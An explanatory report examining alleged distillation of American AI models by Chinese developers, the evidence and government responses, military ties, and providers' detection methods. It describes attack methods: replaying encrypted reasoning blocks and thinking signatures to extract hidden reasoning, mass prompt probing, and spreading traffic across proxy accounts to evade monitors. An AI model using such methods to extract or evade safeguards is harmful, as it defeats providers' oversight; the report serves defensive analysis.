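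The number of accounts is also a poor measure of a campaign's size. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. In one ten-day batch, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which an ordinary user could easily match.

Google published a report on the same day as OpenAI's memo. According to Lawfare, the report described an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, which is close to DeepSeek's February count and far below the later counts.

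### From exchanges to training data

An exchange is one request and its answer. When a developer collects answers to separate mathematics problems, each exchange can become one training example, but an agent working on a software project may need 50 requests to finish one job. If all of DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges came from jobs of that length, they would make 242,000 transcripts, and fewer would remain after DeepSeek discarded the failures. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the small models it distilled from R1.

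Some exchanges with Claude never become training examples. Chinese companies used Claude to clean and grade data, but also as an ordinary programming assistant. Anthropic says that Alibaba used it to build internal infrastructure, reinforcement learning environments and new model architectures. This may have helped Alibaba's research a good deal, but it isn't distillation unless Alibaba also trained on the transcripts.

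Another part of the traffic came from the Chinese companies' customers. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek identified customers using certain programming agents by checking their requests for telltale strings, and Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of its relayed exchanges for training.

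Even if a company never trained on the answers, relaying customers' requests could give those customers better results and reduce the number of its own chips the company needs to serve them. Anthropic does not say what share of its totals consists of relayed requests, or how many of them the companies kept. DeepSeek's count rose about eightyfold between February and September, but part of that rise may reflect relayed requests rather than a larger effort to write training questions.

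The counts can also be too low, because they cover only the Claude traffic that Anthropic noticed and attributed. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so it could train on Claude's answers without querying Claude itself. A company with a low count, or none, may therefore still have a large training set.

Anthropic's evidence about training is most direct where a company used Claude to do the training work. SenseTime allegedly had Claude write its distillation pipeline and then launch and monitor training runs. If so, Anthropic could see what the harvested answers were for. Anthropic also says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on harvested reasoning, but doesn't explain how it knows which versions were trained on it.

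### Connecting the traffic to companies

Anthropic said in February that it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence", using IP addresses, request metadata, signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers. The accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. For Moonshot, the request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

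These details make a simple mistake less likely, though Anthropic published neither the records nor the names. An employee's account is weaker evidence of company involvement than a campaign is, because engineers everywhere try out competitors' products, and some would do so against company rules. The coordination and volume suggest that the companies themselves organized the harvesting.

The evidence about MiniMax concerns the timing of its traffic. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running and compared the traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This fits a company building a training set from the best available model, but a heavy user of programming assistants would also have reason to switch quickly.

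Anthropic is more tentative about Xiaomi. Xiaomi launched its MiMo-V2-Pro model with a free trial and then extended it, which attracted many developers abroad. Most of the requests to Claude began just as the trial was ending. Anthropic says Xiaomi "may have" used the trial to collect programming sessions that it could replay to Claude. Free trials are also a common way to advertise a new model, so the timing alone doesn't show that Xiaomi planned this.

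Shared proxy services make individual requests harder to attribute. Some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described a single proxy network with more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Even if Anthropic is right that a company ran a campaign, it could mistakenly attribute some of another customer's exchanges to that company.

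The relayed requests may be easier to attribute, because if a question typed into what looks like a Chinese company's chatbot reaches Claude, someone must have forwarded it, though not necessarily the developer. Anthropic says that many of the exchanges came from people using third-party routing services, and a dishonest service could substitute one model for another without the developer's knowledge. Anthropic attributes the forwarding to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it doesn't explain how it learned about checks that would have run on DeepSeek's own servers.

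### The extraction of hidden reasoning

OpenAI made a separate accusation against Moonshot on 30 September 2026. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw a small amount of activity on 1 July, then 16,000 suspicious requests from about 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and by 28 July had identified 15,000 suspicious users and stopped the operation.

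The method exploited the way OpenAI's service handles long conversations. The service sends the model's hidden reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, and the software sends the block back with the next request so that OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The operators took a block from one conversation, put it into another, and asked the model there to write out the contents in plain text. The service decrypted the block itself, so the operators didn't have to break the encryption.

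Anthropic describes much the same technique in its accounts of Moonshot and DeepSeek. Claude returns a "thinking signature", a reference that lets Anthropic's system look up the full reasoning later. Anthropic says the companies saved the signatures and had Claude turn them back into reasoning traces in new sessions.

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, an August 2026 paper by independent researchers, showed that attacks of this kind can work in tests on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers sent a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same provider, and the weaker model wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers told the providers about them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Stack reports that related findings raised suspicions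 about Moonshot and about Zhipu's GLM-5.2.

Two competing companies have connected Moonshot to similar techniques on separate services, and outsiders have confirmed that the weakness existed. This is some of the best corroboration in the dispute. But OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and was unsure whether one group was behind all of it. It gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

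OpenAI also did not say how many of the users had ties to Moonshot, which models they targeted, or how often the extraction succeeded. The 16,000 requests average about four per user. Even if all had succeeded, the resulting training set would have been small by these companies' standards, although complete reasoning traces are more useful for training than ordinary answers.

### The White House and the September advisory

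The US government's public accusations became more specific during 2026. In April, Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo describing distillation campaigns "principally based in China" that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Anthropic had reported 24,000 accounts two months earlier, so the White House may have relied partly on the companies' own evidence.

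According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios also said that distillation can remove guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". Anthropic worries instead about models helping with biological weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance.

In July, Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable as a teacher when developing Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). He said there was information to support this but did not describe it.

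The longest official account is the advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September 2026. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of distilling American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and lists many of the models they allegedly used. StepFun, which is not among the companies Anthropic named, allegedly used Claude and GPT models to improve the programming and agent skills of its Step 4 model.

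The agencies give some specific details about MiniMax, saying that it used Claude Code for its own software development and tried prompts meant to convince Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list only models and skills. They don't give the number of exchanges, the accounts, or how investigators identified the senders.

The agencies date DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of DeepSeek's teachers includes GPT-5 and at least one other model released after that period. The table groups the main models by release date and shows which versions of R1 or V3 they could have helped train.

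| American models on the agencies' list | Release | DeepSeek models they could have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025), and later versions |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, Claude Sonnet 4 | February to May 2025 | updates from spring 2025 onwards, such as R1-0528 |
| Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | July and August 2025 | V3.1 (August 2025) at the earliest |
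| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 (December 2025) |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". These are apparently loose names for other small OpenAI models, perhaps GPT-4o mini and members of the GPT-4.1 family.

If the agencies mean DeepSeek's later updates, most of the list becomes possible. The end date still doesn't fit, because Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. V3.1 appeared only two weeks after GPT-5, which leaves little time to collect answers and train on them. The DeepSeek entry also doesn't mention any later versions. It refers to R1 as "released in early 2025", so the agencies evidently mean the accusation to cover the original model as well.

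Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly one of the small models on the advisory's list remain as possible sources for the original R1. None of them was built to write the long reasoning traces for which R1 became known. OpenAI's o1 was built for this and was available in preview from September 2024, but it is not on the list. The advisory therefore gives little support to the suspicion in January 2025 that R1 learned its reasoning from OpenAI.

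The agencies may have carelessly merged reports from different periods into one list. The reports themselves could still be true, and DeepSeek could well have used many of these models at some point. But the advisory doesn't establish which American model helped to train which version of R1 or V3.

The Moonshot entry also lists two teachers that are odd choices. One is GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download, so Moonshot would not have needed a false account or a proxy service to use it. The other is GPT-3, which dates from 2020 and is far weaker than Moonshot's own models.

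Anthropic's September report doesn't obviously support the agencies' claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Fable 5. Anthropic says that only one distillation case in the report involved a Fable or Mythos model. It says Zhipu tried to harvest cyber skills from Fable but gave up, and it names only Opus in its account of Moonshot. Anthropic published only a selection of cases and may have left out a Moonshot campaign against Fable, though that would be strange, since the White House had already made the accusation publicly.

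### The claim about GPT-6 Astra

In late October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. It cited people with direct knowledge of the matter. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* identified the models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek launched on 17 October. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters.

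OpenAI began releasing Astra only about six weeks before the DeepSeek update, an interval nearly as short as the 37 days between Fable 5 and Kimi K3. But an update to an existing model may need only another round of fine-tuning, so distillation could plausibly have contributed more to the DeepSeek update than it could to a new flagship.

IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* adds that, according to the sources, tighter defences at Anthropic had pushed the Chinese companies towards OpenAI. It also notes that nobody has published server logs, account records or training data to support the claim. If the sources are right, the companies still value American models enough for distillation to look for another when one becomes harder to use.

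### Denials and countercharges

In July 2026 Moonshot denied that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial doesn't rule out a smaller role for distillation, since a company can do most of the work on a model itself and still use another model's answers in part of the training. DeepSeek's reply in *Nature* predates all the accusations of 2026, so it doesn't address them.

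The Chinese government has responded more forcefully. Chen and Li report that on 9 September a commerce ministry spokesperson said the agencies' accusations had no legal basis and accused Washington of a "double standard". The spokesperson promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the exchange came before planned talks between the two countries.

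The accusers accept the ministry's main argument, that developers everywhere use distillation. They accuse the Chinese developers of using false identities and stolen payment cards and of breaking terms of service, which the popularity of distillation would not excuse.

Less than a week after Kratsios accused Moonshot, Beijing made the reverse accusation, saying that American companies were training their models on Chinese ones, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Americans do distil Chinese models. For example, a team that included Stanford researchers trained s1.1 on R1's reasoning traces. But this was authorized, because DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation. The countercharge shows that Americans consider distillation a normal method, but the two cases would be equivalent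 only if there were evidence that American companies had broken Chinese developers' terms.

Another charge of hypocrisy against the American developers is that they trained their own models on enormous amounts of other people's writing, mostly without asking. In 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had earlier ruled that training on books could be fair use but that this did not excuse the pirated copies.

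A Chinese developer could make a similar argument about answers it had paid for, but Claude's customers accept terms that forbid using its answers to train a competitor. The charge of hypocrisy has some merit when the accusers allege theft, but it is irrelevant to whether DeepSeek or Alibaba sent the requests.

Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai argue that the United States has used the issue of distillation to align its companies, Congress and government agencies behind a common policy. Anthropic connected the issue to policy from the start, arguing in February that distillation makes export controls on chips look less effective than they are because people mistake copied abilities for Chinese innovation. A company can use true findings to argue for a policy it already favours, so the motive is a reason to ask for the records but not to dismiss the findings.

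### Courts and admissions

No court appears to have tested any of these allegations. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global (2026) that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A breach-of-contract claim might be simpler, but the provider would have to show that the developer was behind accounts opened under false names. It might also have to hand over internal evidence it has so far kept secret.

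Bessent has suggested sanctions instead, writing in July that they would be "on the table" when distillation campaigns "cross the line into IP theft". Sanctions don't require the government to prove its case at a public trial, so it could punish a company without establishing what the company had done.

Some use of American models is undisputed because Chinese researchers have described it in their own papers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for its report in The Straits Times. Besides Alibaba's work with GPT-4 answers, it found a February 2026 paper by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents, then trained a smaller model on those plans. The university, Meituan and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters.

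These papers confirm that Chinese companies train on American models' answers and that at least some researchers saw no need to hide it. They do not confirm the allegations of secret campaigns disguised behind thousands of false accounts, because the projects they describe were published and used older models and modest amounts of data.

Chinese officials have been more flexible in private than in public. At meetings in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American counterparts that they were open to acting against it when it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no concrete commitments. Another person told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection of its answers.

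## What links the accused developers to states and armed forces

The accused developers have very different ties to the Chinese state. The Pentagon lists Alibaba and SenseTime as Chinese military companies. DeepSeek is not on that list, but Chinese military buyers have repeatedly asked for tools built on its models. Much less is on record about Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Xiaomi. So far no public evidence shows that the Chinese armed forces ordered the distillation of an American model.

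### Ownership and funding

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also runs DeepSeek. Alibaba, SenseTime and Xiaomi are publicly traded. Two of the start-ups have taken state money. Zhipu received it from funds owned by the city of Hangzhou in March 2025, and StepFun received it from a Shanghai state fund. Alibaba has invested in both MiniMax and Moonshot.

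Chinese cities invest in many young technology companies, often hoping for jobs and tax revenue, so a stake of this kind is weak evidence of a military purpose. It may give officials information or some influence. Anthropic does not allege that any of these investors took part in the harvesting.

### Official designation

On 10 June 2026 the Pentagon published its yearly list of Chinese military companies, which US law requires. It had announced an almost identical list in February and then withdrawn it, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) explains each company's listing in a sentence or two. Many of these explanations mention SASAC, the body that holds the central government's shares in state companies, or MIIT, the industry ministry. The table compares the explanations for the two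 accused developers on the list with those for three other companies.

| Company | Tie to the state that the Pentagon asserts |
|---|---|
| AVIC (military aircraft) | directly owned and controlled by SASAC |
| Hikvision (surveillance cameras) | indirectly owned by SASAC, directly affiliated with the Chinese military |
| Tencent (internet services) | indirectly affiliated with the Chinese military |
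| Alibaba | indirectly affiliated with SASAC, affiliated with MIIT |
| SenseTime | indirectly affiliated with SASAC, affiliated with MIIT |

In the notice, the Pentagon counts Alibaba as a contributor to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces, because of the company's affiliation with MIIT. It does not claim that the state owns Alibaba or that Alibaba sells anything to the army. The notice doesn't describe the affiliation, so readers can't tell whether it is a joint research programme or a weaker tie.

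Alibaba sued in June and denies any military ties. It says its products are for retail, logistics and enterprise technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. On 26 October a federal judge blocked a related rule that had caused Alibaba to lose many of its lobbyists, but left the company on the list. Fakti.bg's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) adds that the court wants to examine the Pentagon's evidence before ruling on the designation itself.

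Xiaomi's history is a reason to wait for that ruling. The Pentagon put Xiaomi on an earlier list of military companies in January 2021. According to NOQ Report's *Chinese Military Firms Challenge Pentagon to Reverse Trump’s Investment Ban* (2021), a judge suspended the decision in March for lack of "substantial evidence", and the Pentagon removed the company in May. The June 2026 list does not include Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun or Zhipu.

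The Commerce Department keeps a separate Entity List of organizations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. It added SenseTime in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, and Zhipu in January 2025 for allegedly helping to modernize China's military through AI research. Both companies rejected the accusations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a panel of several government departments approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The reason for adding it was its contribution to China's military and intelligence work, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). The panel's approval means officials found the case against DeepSeek convincing, but outsiders have not seen that case.

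In November 2026 the department also listed Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, citing a risk that it would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Alibaba says Apex has never done so, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. The dispute is about export controls and provides no further evidence of military ties.

### Legal duties

Chinese law requires companies to give the authorities access to data on request, as GMX notes, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organization in the country, including all the accused developers, to support intelligence work. An intelligence service doesn't need these laws to obtain a model that DeepSeek or Alibaba has already published, so they matter more for what the companies keep private, such as unreleased models, customers' conversations and the answers harvested from Claude or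 GPT.

Evidence that a developer had handed something over would be stronger than the law alone. A US official claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek had shared user information with Chinese agencies. US lawmakers had earlier said that the company sends American users' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. Both claims concern user data rather than harvested answers. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters report, says DeepSeek did not respond to questions about its privacy practices.

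### What the army and police have bought

The same State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official said that procurement records of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and the defence industry mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, and that the company had provided technology services to PLA research institutes. Reuters could not verify the records. GMX nevertheless presents the 150 mentions as Reuters' own finding from documents.

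The official's most important claim, quoted in Capital Brief's *US accuses DeepSeek of aiding China’s military, evading export controls*, was that this support "goes above and beyond open-source access". DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military contractor can use them without the company's help or knowledge. The tie would be much closer if DeepSeek's own engineers worked for the PLA, but the official gave no public evidence that they did.

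Later searches of procurement records found many contractors of the first kind. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the contracts. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei's chips. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these documents are a tiny part of the PLA's purchasing.

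Reuters counted only about a dozen tenders from PLA-affiliated bodies that mentioned DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News (2025). The three counts are hard to compare because the official counted mentions, which can occur several times in one document, while Reuters counted tenders and may have searched fewer records.

Some of the requests concern weapons. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request for a DeepSeek-based command system to control a group of unmanned vehicles. Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a vehicle in February 2025 that ran on DeepSeek and could carry out combat-support tasks autonomously. Other documented uses are more ordinary. A senior aircraft designer said his team used DeepSeek in its research, and GMX reports that military medical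 facilities used it for diagnosis and training.

The Decoder notes that Alibaba's Qwen also appears in the military documents Reuters reviewed. Alibaba declined to comment on military use of Qwen, and DeepSeek, Norinco and the Chinese defence ministry did not respond, according to DroneXL (2025).

A tender shows what a military unit wanted, but often not what it received. The Jerusalem Post mentions a PLA tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone fulfilled it. The PLA issued that tender in November 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1, so it can't have been a request for those models. The Decoder reports that three Georgetown University researchers who read thousands of PLA requests describe an army that is still testing AI. Research papers need similar caution. Recorded Future (2025), a security company that studied PLA writing on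 generative AI, warns that such sources do not necessarily represent official policy.

Some of the papers express doubts about DeepSeek's models. Cheung and Lau cite military researchers who found R1 too large for small drones and reported that the more compact V3 sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Even institutes that favour DeepSeek want oversight that preserves human authority over it, so these researchers evidently don't regard a model that acts without approval as an advantage in itself.

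Police forces have tried using DeepSeek to analyse surveillance video, combine case files and advise officers on the street. Cheung and Lau write that most of these projects are still pilots and that police mostly use the model to draft documents. Their source for the second claim is a 2024 book, which can't have covered DeepSeek's spread in 2025, which makes the claim uncertain.

### Military and police requests that reached Claude

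Anthropic's September 2026 report describes three cases of sensitive state work among the customers' requests that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded to Claude.

In the Moonshot case, a user whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the PLA uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities and institutes of a state-owned defence electronics group. Anthropic did not publish the basis for its judgment about the user.

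The other two cases involve DeepSeek. In one, engineers were building a case management system for a city police force, and one of them made a tool that uses a national ID number to check a person's movements against police records. In the other, an IT operator was working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and the requests exposed working passwords for a government database. This second case is evidence of Russian use of a Chinese service, but not of a tie between DeepSeek and the Russian state.

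The three cases show who uses these companies' services, but not that an army or police force asked for Claude's answers, ordered any distillation, or deployed a distilled model. Since DeepSeek allegedly chose which requests to forward based on the customer's programming software, the police engineers and the Russian operator probably got no special treatment. The forwarding also exposed Chinese surveillance data to an American company. A developer working closely with the security services would have had good reason to prevent that, unless it didn't know what its customers were sending.

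The users in these cases were also sending their requests to the safeguarded model itself. Anthropic does not say whether Claude refused any of these requests. If Claude answered them, a distilled copy without refusals would have made little difference to this surveillance work. Anthropic also does not say whether Moonshot kept the surveillance user's exchanges for training.

### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

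NSA, CISA and FBI write in their summary that six companies extracted data from American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Later they write that China's AI sector as a whole adopted distillation as a strategy, "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". These claims differ slightly, because a government could know about the general strategy without knowing about DeepSeek's false accounts. The agencies cite no evidence with either statement.

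US intelligence standards define "likely" as a probability of 55% to 80%. If the agencies are using the word in that sense, they allow at least a one-in-five chance that the government did not know.

They leave open which officials knew, when they found out and whether they approved. Newspapers had reported OpenAI's suspicions about DeepSeek by January 2025, so any official who followed the news knew at least of the allegation from then on. Evidence that officials knew earlier would reveal more about the state's role. Reuters reported that developers had asked the industry ministry where ordinary use of a foreign model ends, which suggests that the ministry knew about the practice by mid-2026 and that the companies did not have clear instructions.

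Awareness is a much weaker link than direction, which would mean officials told a company to distil an American model, or control, which would mean they could decide how it did so. Some press coverage has blurred the difference. CyberScoop wrote that, according to the advisory, distillation is a critical part of China's "AI industrial policy", which would make it a government policy. The agencies had called it the core of the companies' model development.

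The Chinese government rejects the accusations as a whole. According to the Associated Press, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called on Washington to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to its own technological strength. The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry objected that the United States was using security agencies to intervene in ordinary business.

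### What distillation adds to a model anyone can download

An army can get a model without refusals by downloading an open-weight model and training the refusals away, so it does not need to distil Claude. In 2024, a group that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence work that they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama. An army that needs a small model for a drone can also distil a larger open-weight model, with full access to the larger model's output probabilities.

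Unauthorized distillation can give a model abilities that so far exist only in closed American models. A state institution might reach those closed models through a proxy service, but their provider could monitor its use and cut it off. Running an open-weight model on the institution's own computers avoids both problems, though such a model is usually less capable. Distillation narrows that gap, and if the developer of the distilled model publishes its weights, any army can use it, even in a country with no AI industry.

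Distillation benefits the state mostly by providing capabilities sooner. Suppose, for illustration, that distillation accounted for four of the 158 points that Kimi K3 scored on Epoch AI's index. At the American frontier's pace of about 1.2 points a month, a military user of K3 would have gained a little over three months. Three months could be valuable in cyber operations, because an attacker can exploit a flaw until somebody fixes it. It would matter much less for drafting police reports, or for a drone that can only run a small model.

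Distillation may also save money. According to Axios, Michael Kratsios of the White House said that it lets foreign developers release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Most of the saving goes to the developer, since a military user can download an open-weight model for free regardless of what it cost to make. The state gains directly if it would otherwise have paid for the research or supplied scarce chips.

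An army may not need the best model in the world to track dissidents or plan an attack. A model a few months behind could be enough, particularly against an opponent with nothing comparable. This could be true even if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is right to say that China "can never get ahead" by distilling American models.

The three US agencies go further and argue that distillation strengthens China's military. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports their view that distillation lets Chinese models close the gap with American models without the full cost of research and computing power, and that better models improve China's military and cyberattack capabilities. This is plausible, but the second step is an inference, since nobody has publicly identified a military system that performs better because of answers taken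 from an American model.

The existing evidence is poorly suited to finding a link between distillation and military use. Most of the documented military interest in DeepSeek dates from 2025 and concerns V3 and R1, for which the evidence of distillation is weakest. The large harvesting campaigns that Anthropic describes mostly contributed to models from 2026 or later, and much less is publicly known about how the PLA uses those.

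## How providers detect distillation

A provider can look for distillation in the requests it receives, in the links between the accounts that send them, and in the finished student model. Large, repetitive campaigns are fairly easy to spot, but it is much harder to find a campaign that spreads ordinary-looking requests over thousands of accounts, or to prove which company ran it. Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how it detects distillation, but only in outline, so the best measurements come from researchers working with public data.

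### Signs in the requests

On its own, a request meant to produce training data usually looks harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". According to Anthropic, the purpose becomes clear when variations of the prompt arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

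Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning are more revealing. Anthropic describes a developer that sent over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to make Claude disclose its reasoning. Most failed, but the developer used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Another asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic now uses two classifiers trained to recognize such attempts, and had internal and external teams try to get past them.

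The Frontier Model Forum warns that detection is difficult because people also use every technique on its list for legitimate purposes. For example, a teacher may want each step of a solution written out, and a researcher may ask a model to criticize another model's reasoning.

Providers can also compare whole batches of requests with past traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, convert each request into a list of numbers, chosen so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then calculate

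MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are random requests from past traffic, y and y′ are random requests from the new batch, E is an average, and k measures how similar two requests are. If the new batch resembles past traffic, the terms cancel. If the new requests resemble each other more than they resemble past ones, the result is large and the detector raises an alarm.

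With batches of 1,500 requests, the detector raised false alarms 0.3% of the time and caught every batch that came entirely from a distiller. It caught 93.7% of batches when a tenth of the requests came from a distiller, and 59.0% when a twentieth did.

These results are probably too optimistic. Liu and colleagues drew their ordinary test requests from the same collections they had used to calibrate the detector, but a real provider's traffic changes from week to week. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied the same kind of test to 24 weeks of real chatbot conversations. The test's false alarm rate was 11.6%, although Khilar had set it to 1%. The test caught 60% of the campaigns that used generated mathematics problems, but only 1% of those that used a broad mix of instructions.

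### Why a limit on each account is not enough

A simpler defence is to limit how many requests each account can send. Anthropic's published counts show why this works against only some campaigns.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 day | about 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning reasoning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | about 280 |
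| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed requests | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | under 6 |

The averages are approximate, and the one for Zhipu assumes that all its requests went through the 273 accounts that Anthropic mentions.

If a provider limited each account to 500 requests a day, Alibaba's average account would exceed the limit, but Moonshot's would use only about 1% of it. A limit of five would catch Moonshot's accounts, but it would also catch ordinary users who ask a chatbot six questions in a day. It would make programming agents unusable too, since a single job can take dozens of requests.

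A limit might only slow Alibaba down. At 500 requests per account, it would need 6,000 accounts to keep up its peak rate. It already had one pool of nearly 5,000, and when Anthropic banned those accounts, it quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

Together, Moonshot's 5,380 accounts sent nearly 30,000 requests a day. If the provider knows that the accounts belong to one customer, it can judge that total instead of each account's small share. It can also ban the whole group, so the customer can't continue with the remaining accounts.

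Khilar tested group monitors, which summarize the topics each account asks about, compare them with the previous month's traffic, and look for groups of accounts that depart from it in the same way. Each simulated campaign used 50 accounts that were no busier than ordinary ones. Monitors that examined accounts individually caught at most 1% of these campaigns. On 17 later weeks of conversations that Khilar had not used to design the system, group monitors caught the simplest campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

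However, the simulated campaigns' 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all the accounts Khilar monitored at a time, whereas a campaign against a large provider might involve well under 1%. When a campaign's share was 2.5% or less, no detector found it reliably without too many false alarms. Khilar also concludes that it may be impossible to detect relayed traffic like Moonshot's from the content of requests alone, because real customers wrote the questions.

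Avoiding detection made campaigns less effective. Khilar trained a very small student model on 3,000 answers from each kind of campaign. An undisguised campaign raised its score on a mathematics test by 10.4 percentage points, while campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4 points because they had to include less useful material. A large developer might make up the difference by collecting more answers, but this would take more accounts and time.

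### Linking accounts

Payment records, network addresses and registration details can connect accounts whose requests look unrelated. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for coordinated groups of accounts and sudden changes in identifying information, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies also list as warning signs subscriptions used around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

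Each of these signs has innocent explanations. A company may pay for 200 employees with one card, and an automated job may run all night. The signs are more useful in combination. Alibaba's first pool used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet addresses, and few honest customers would have a reason to use all three.

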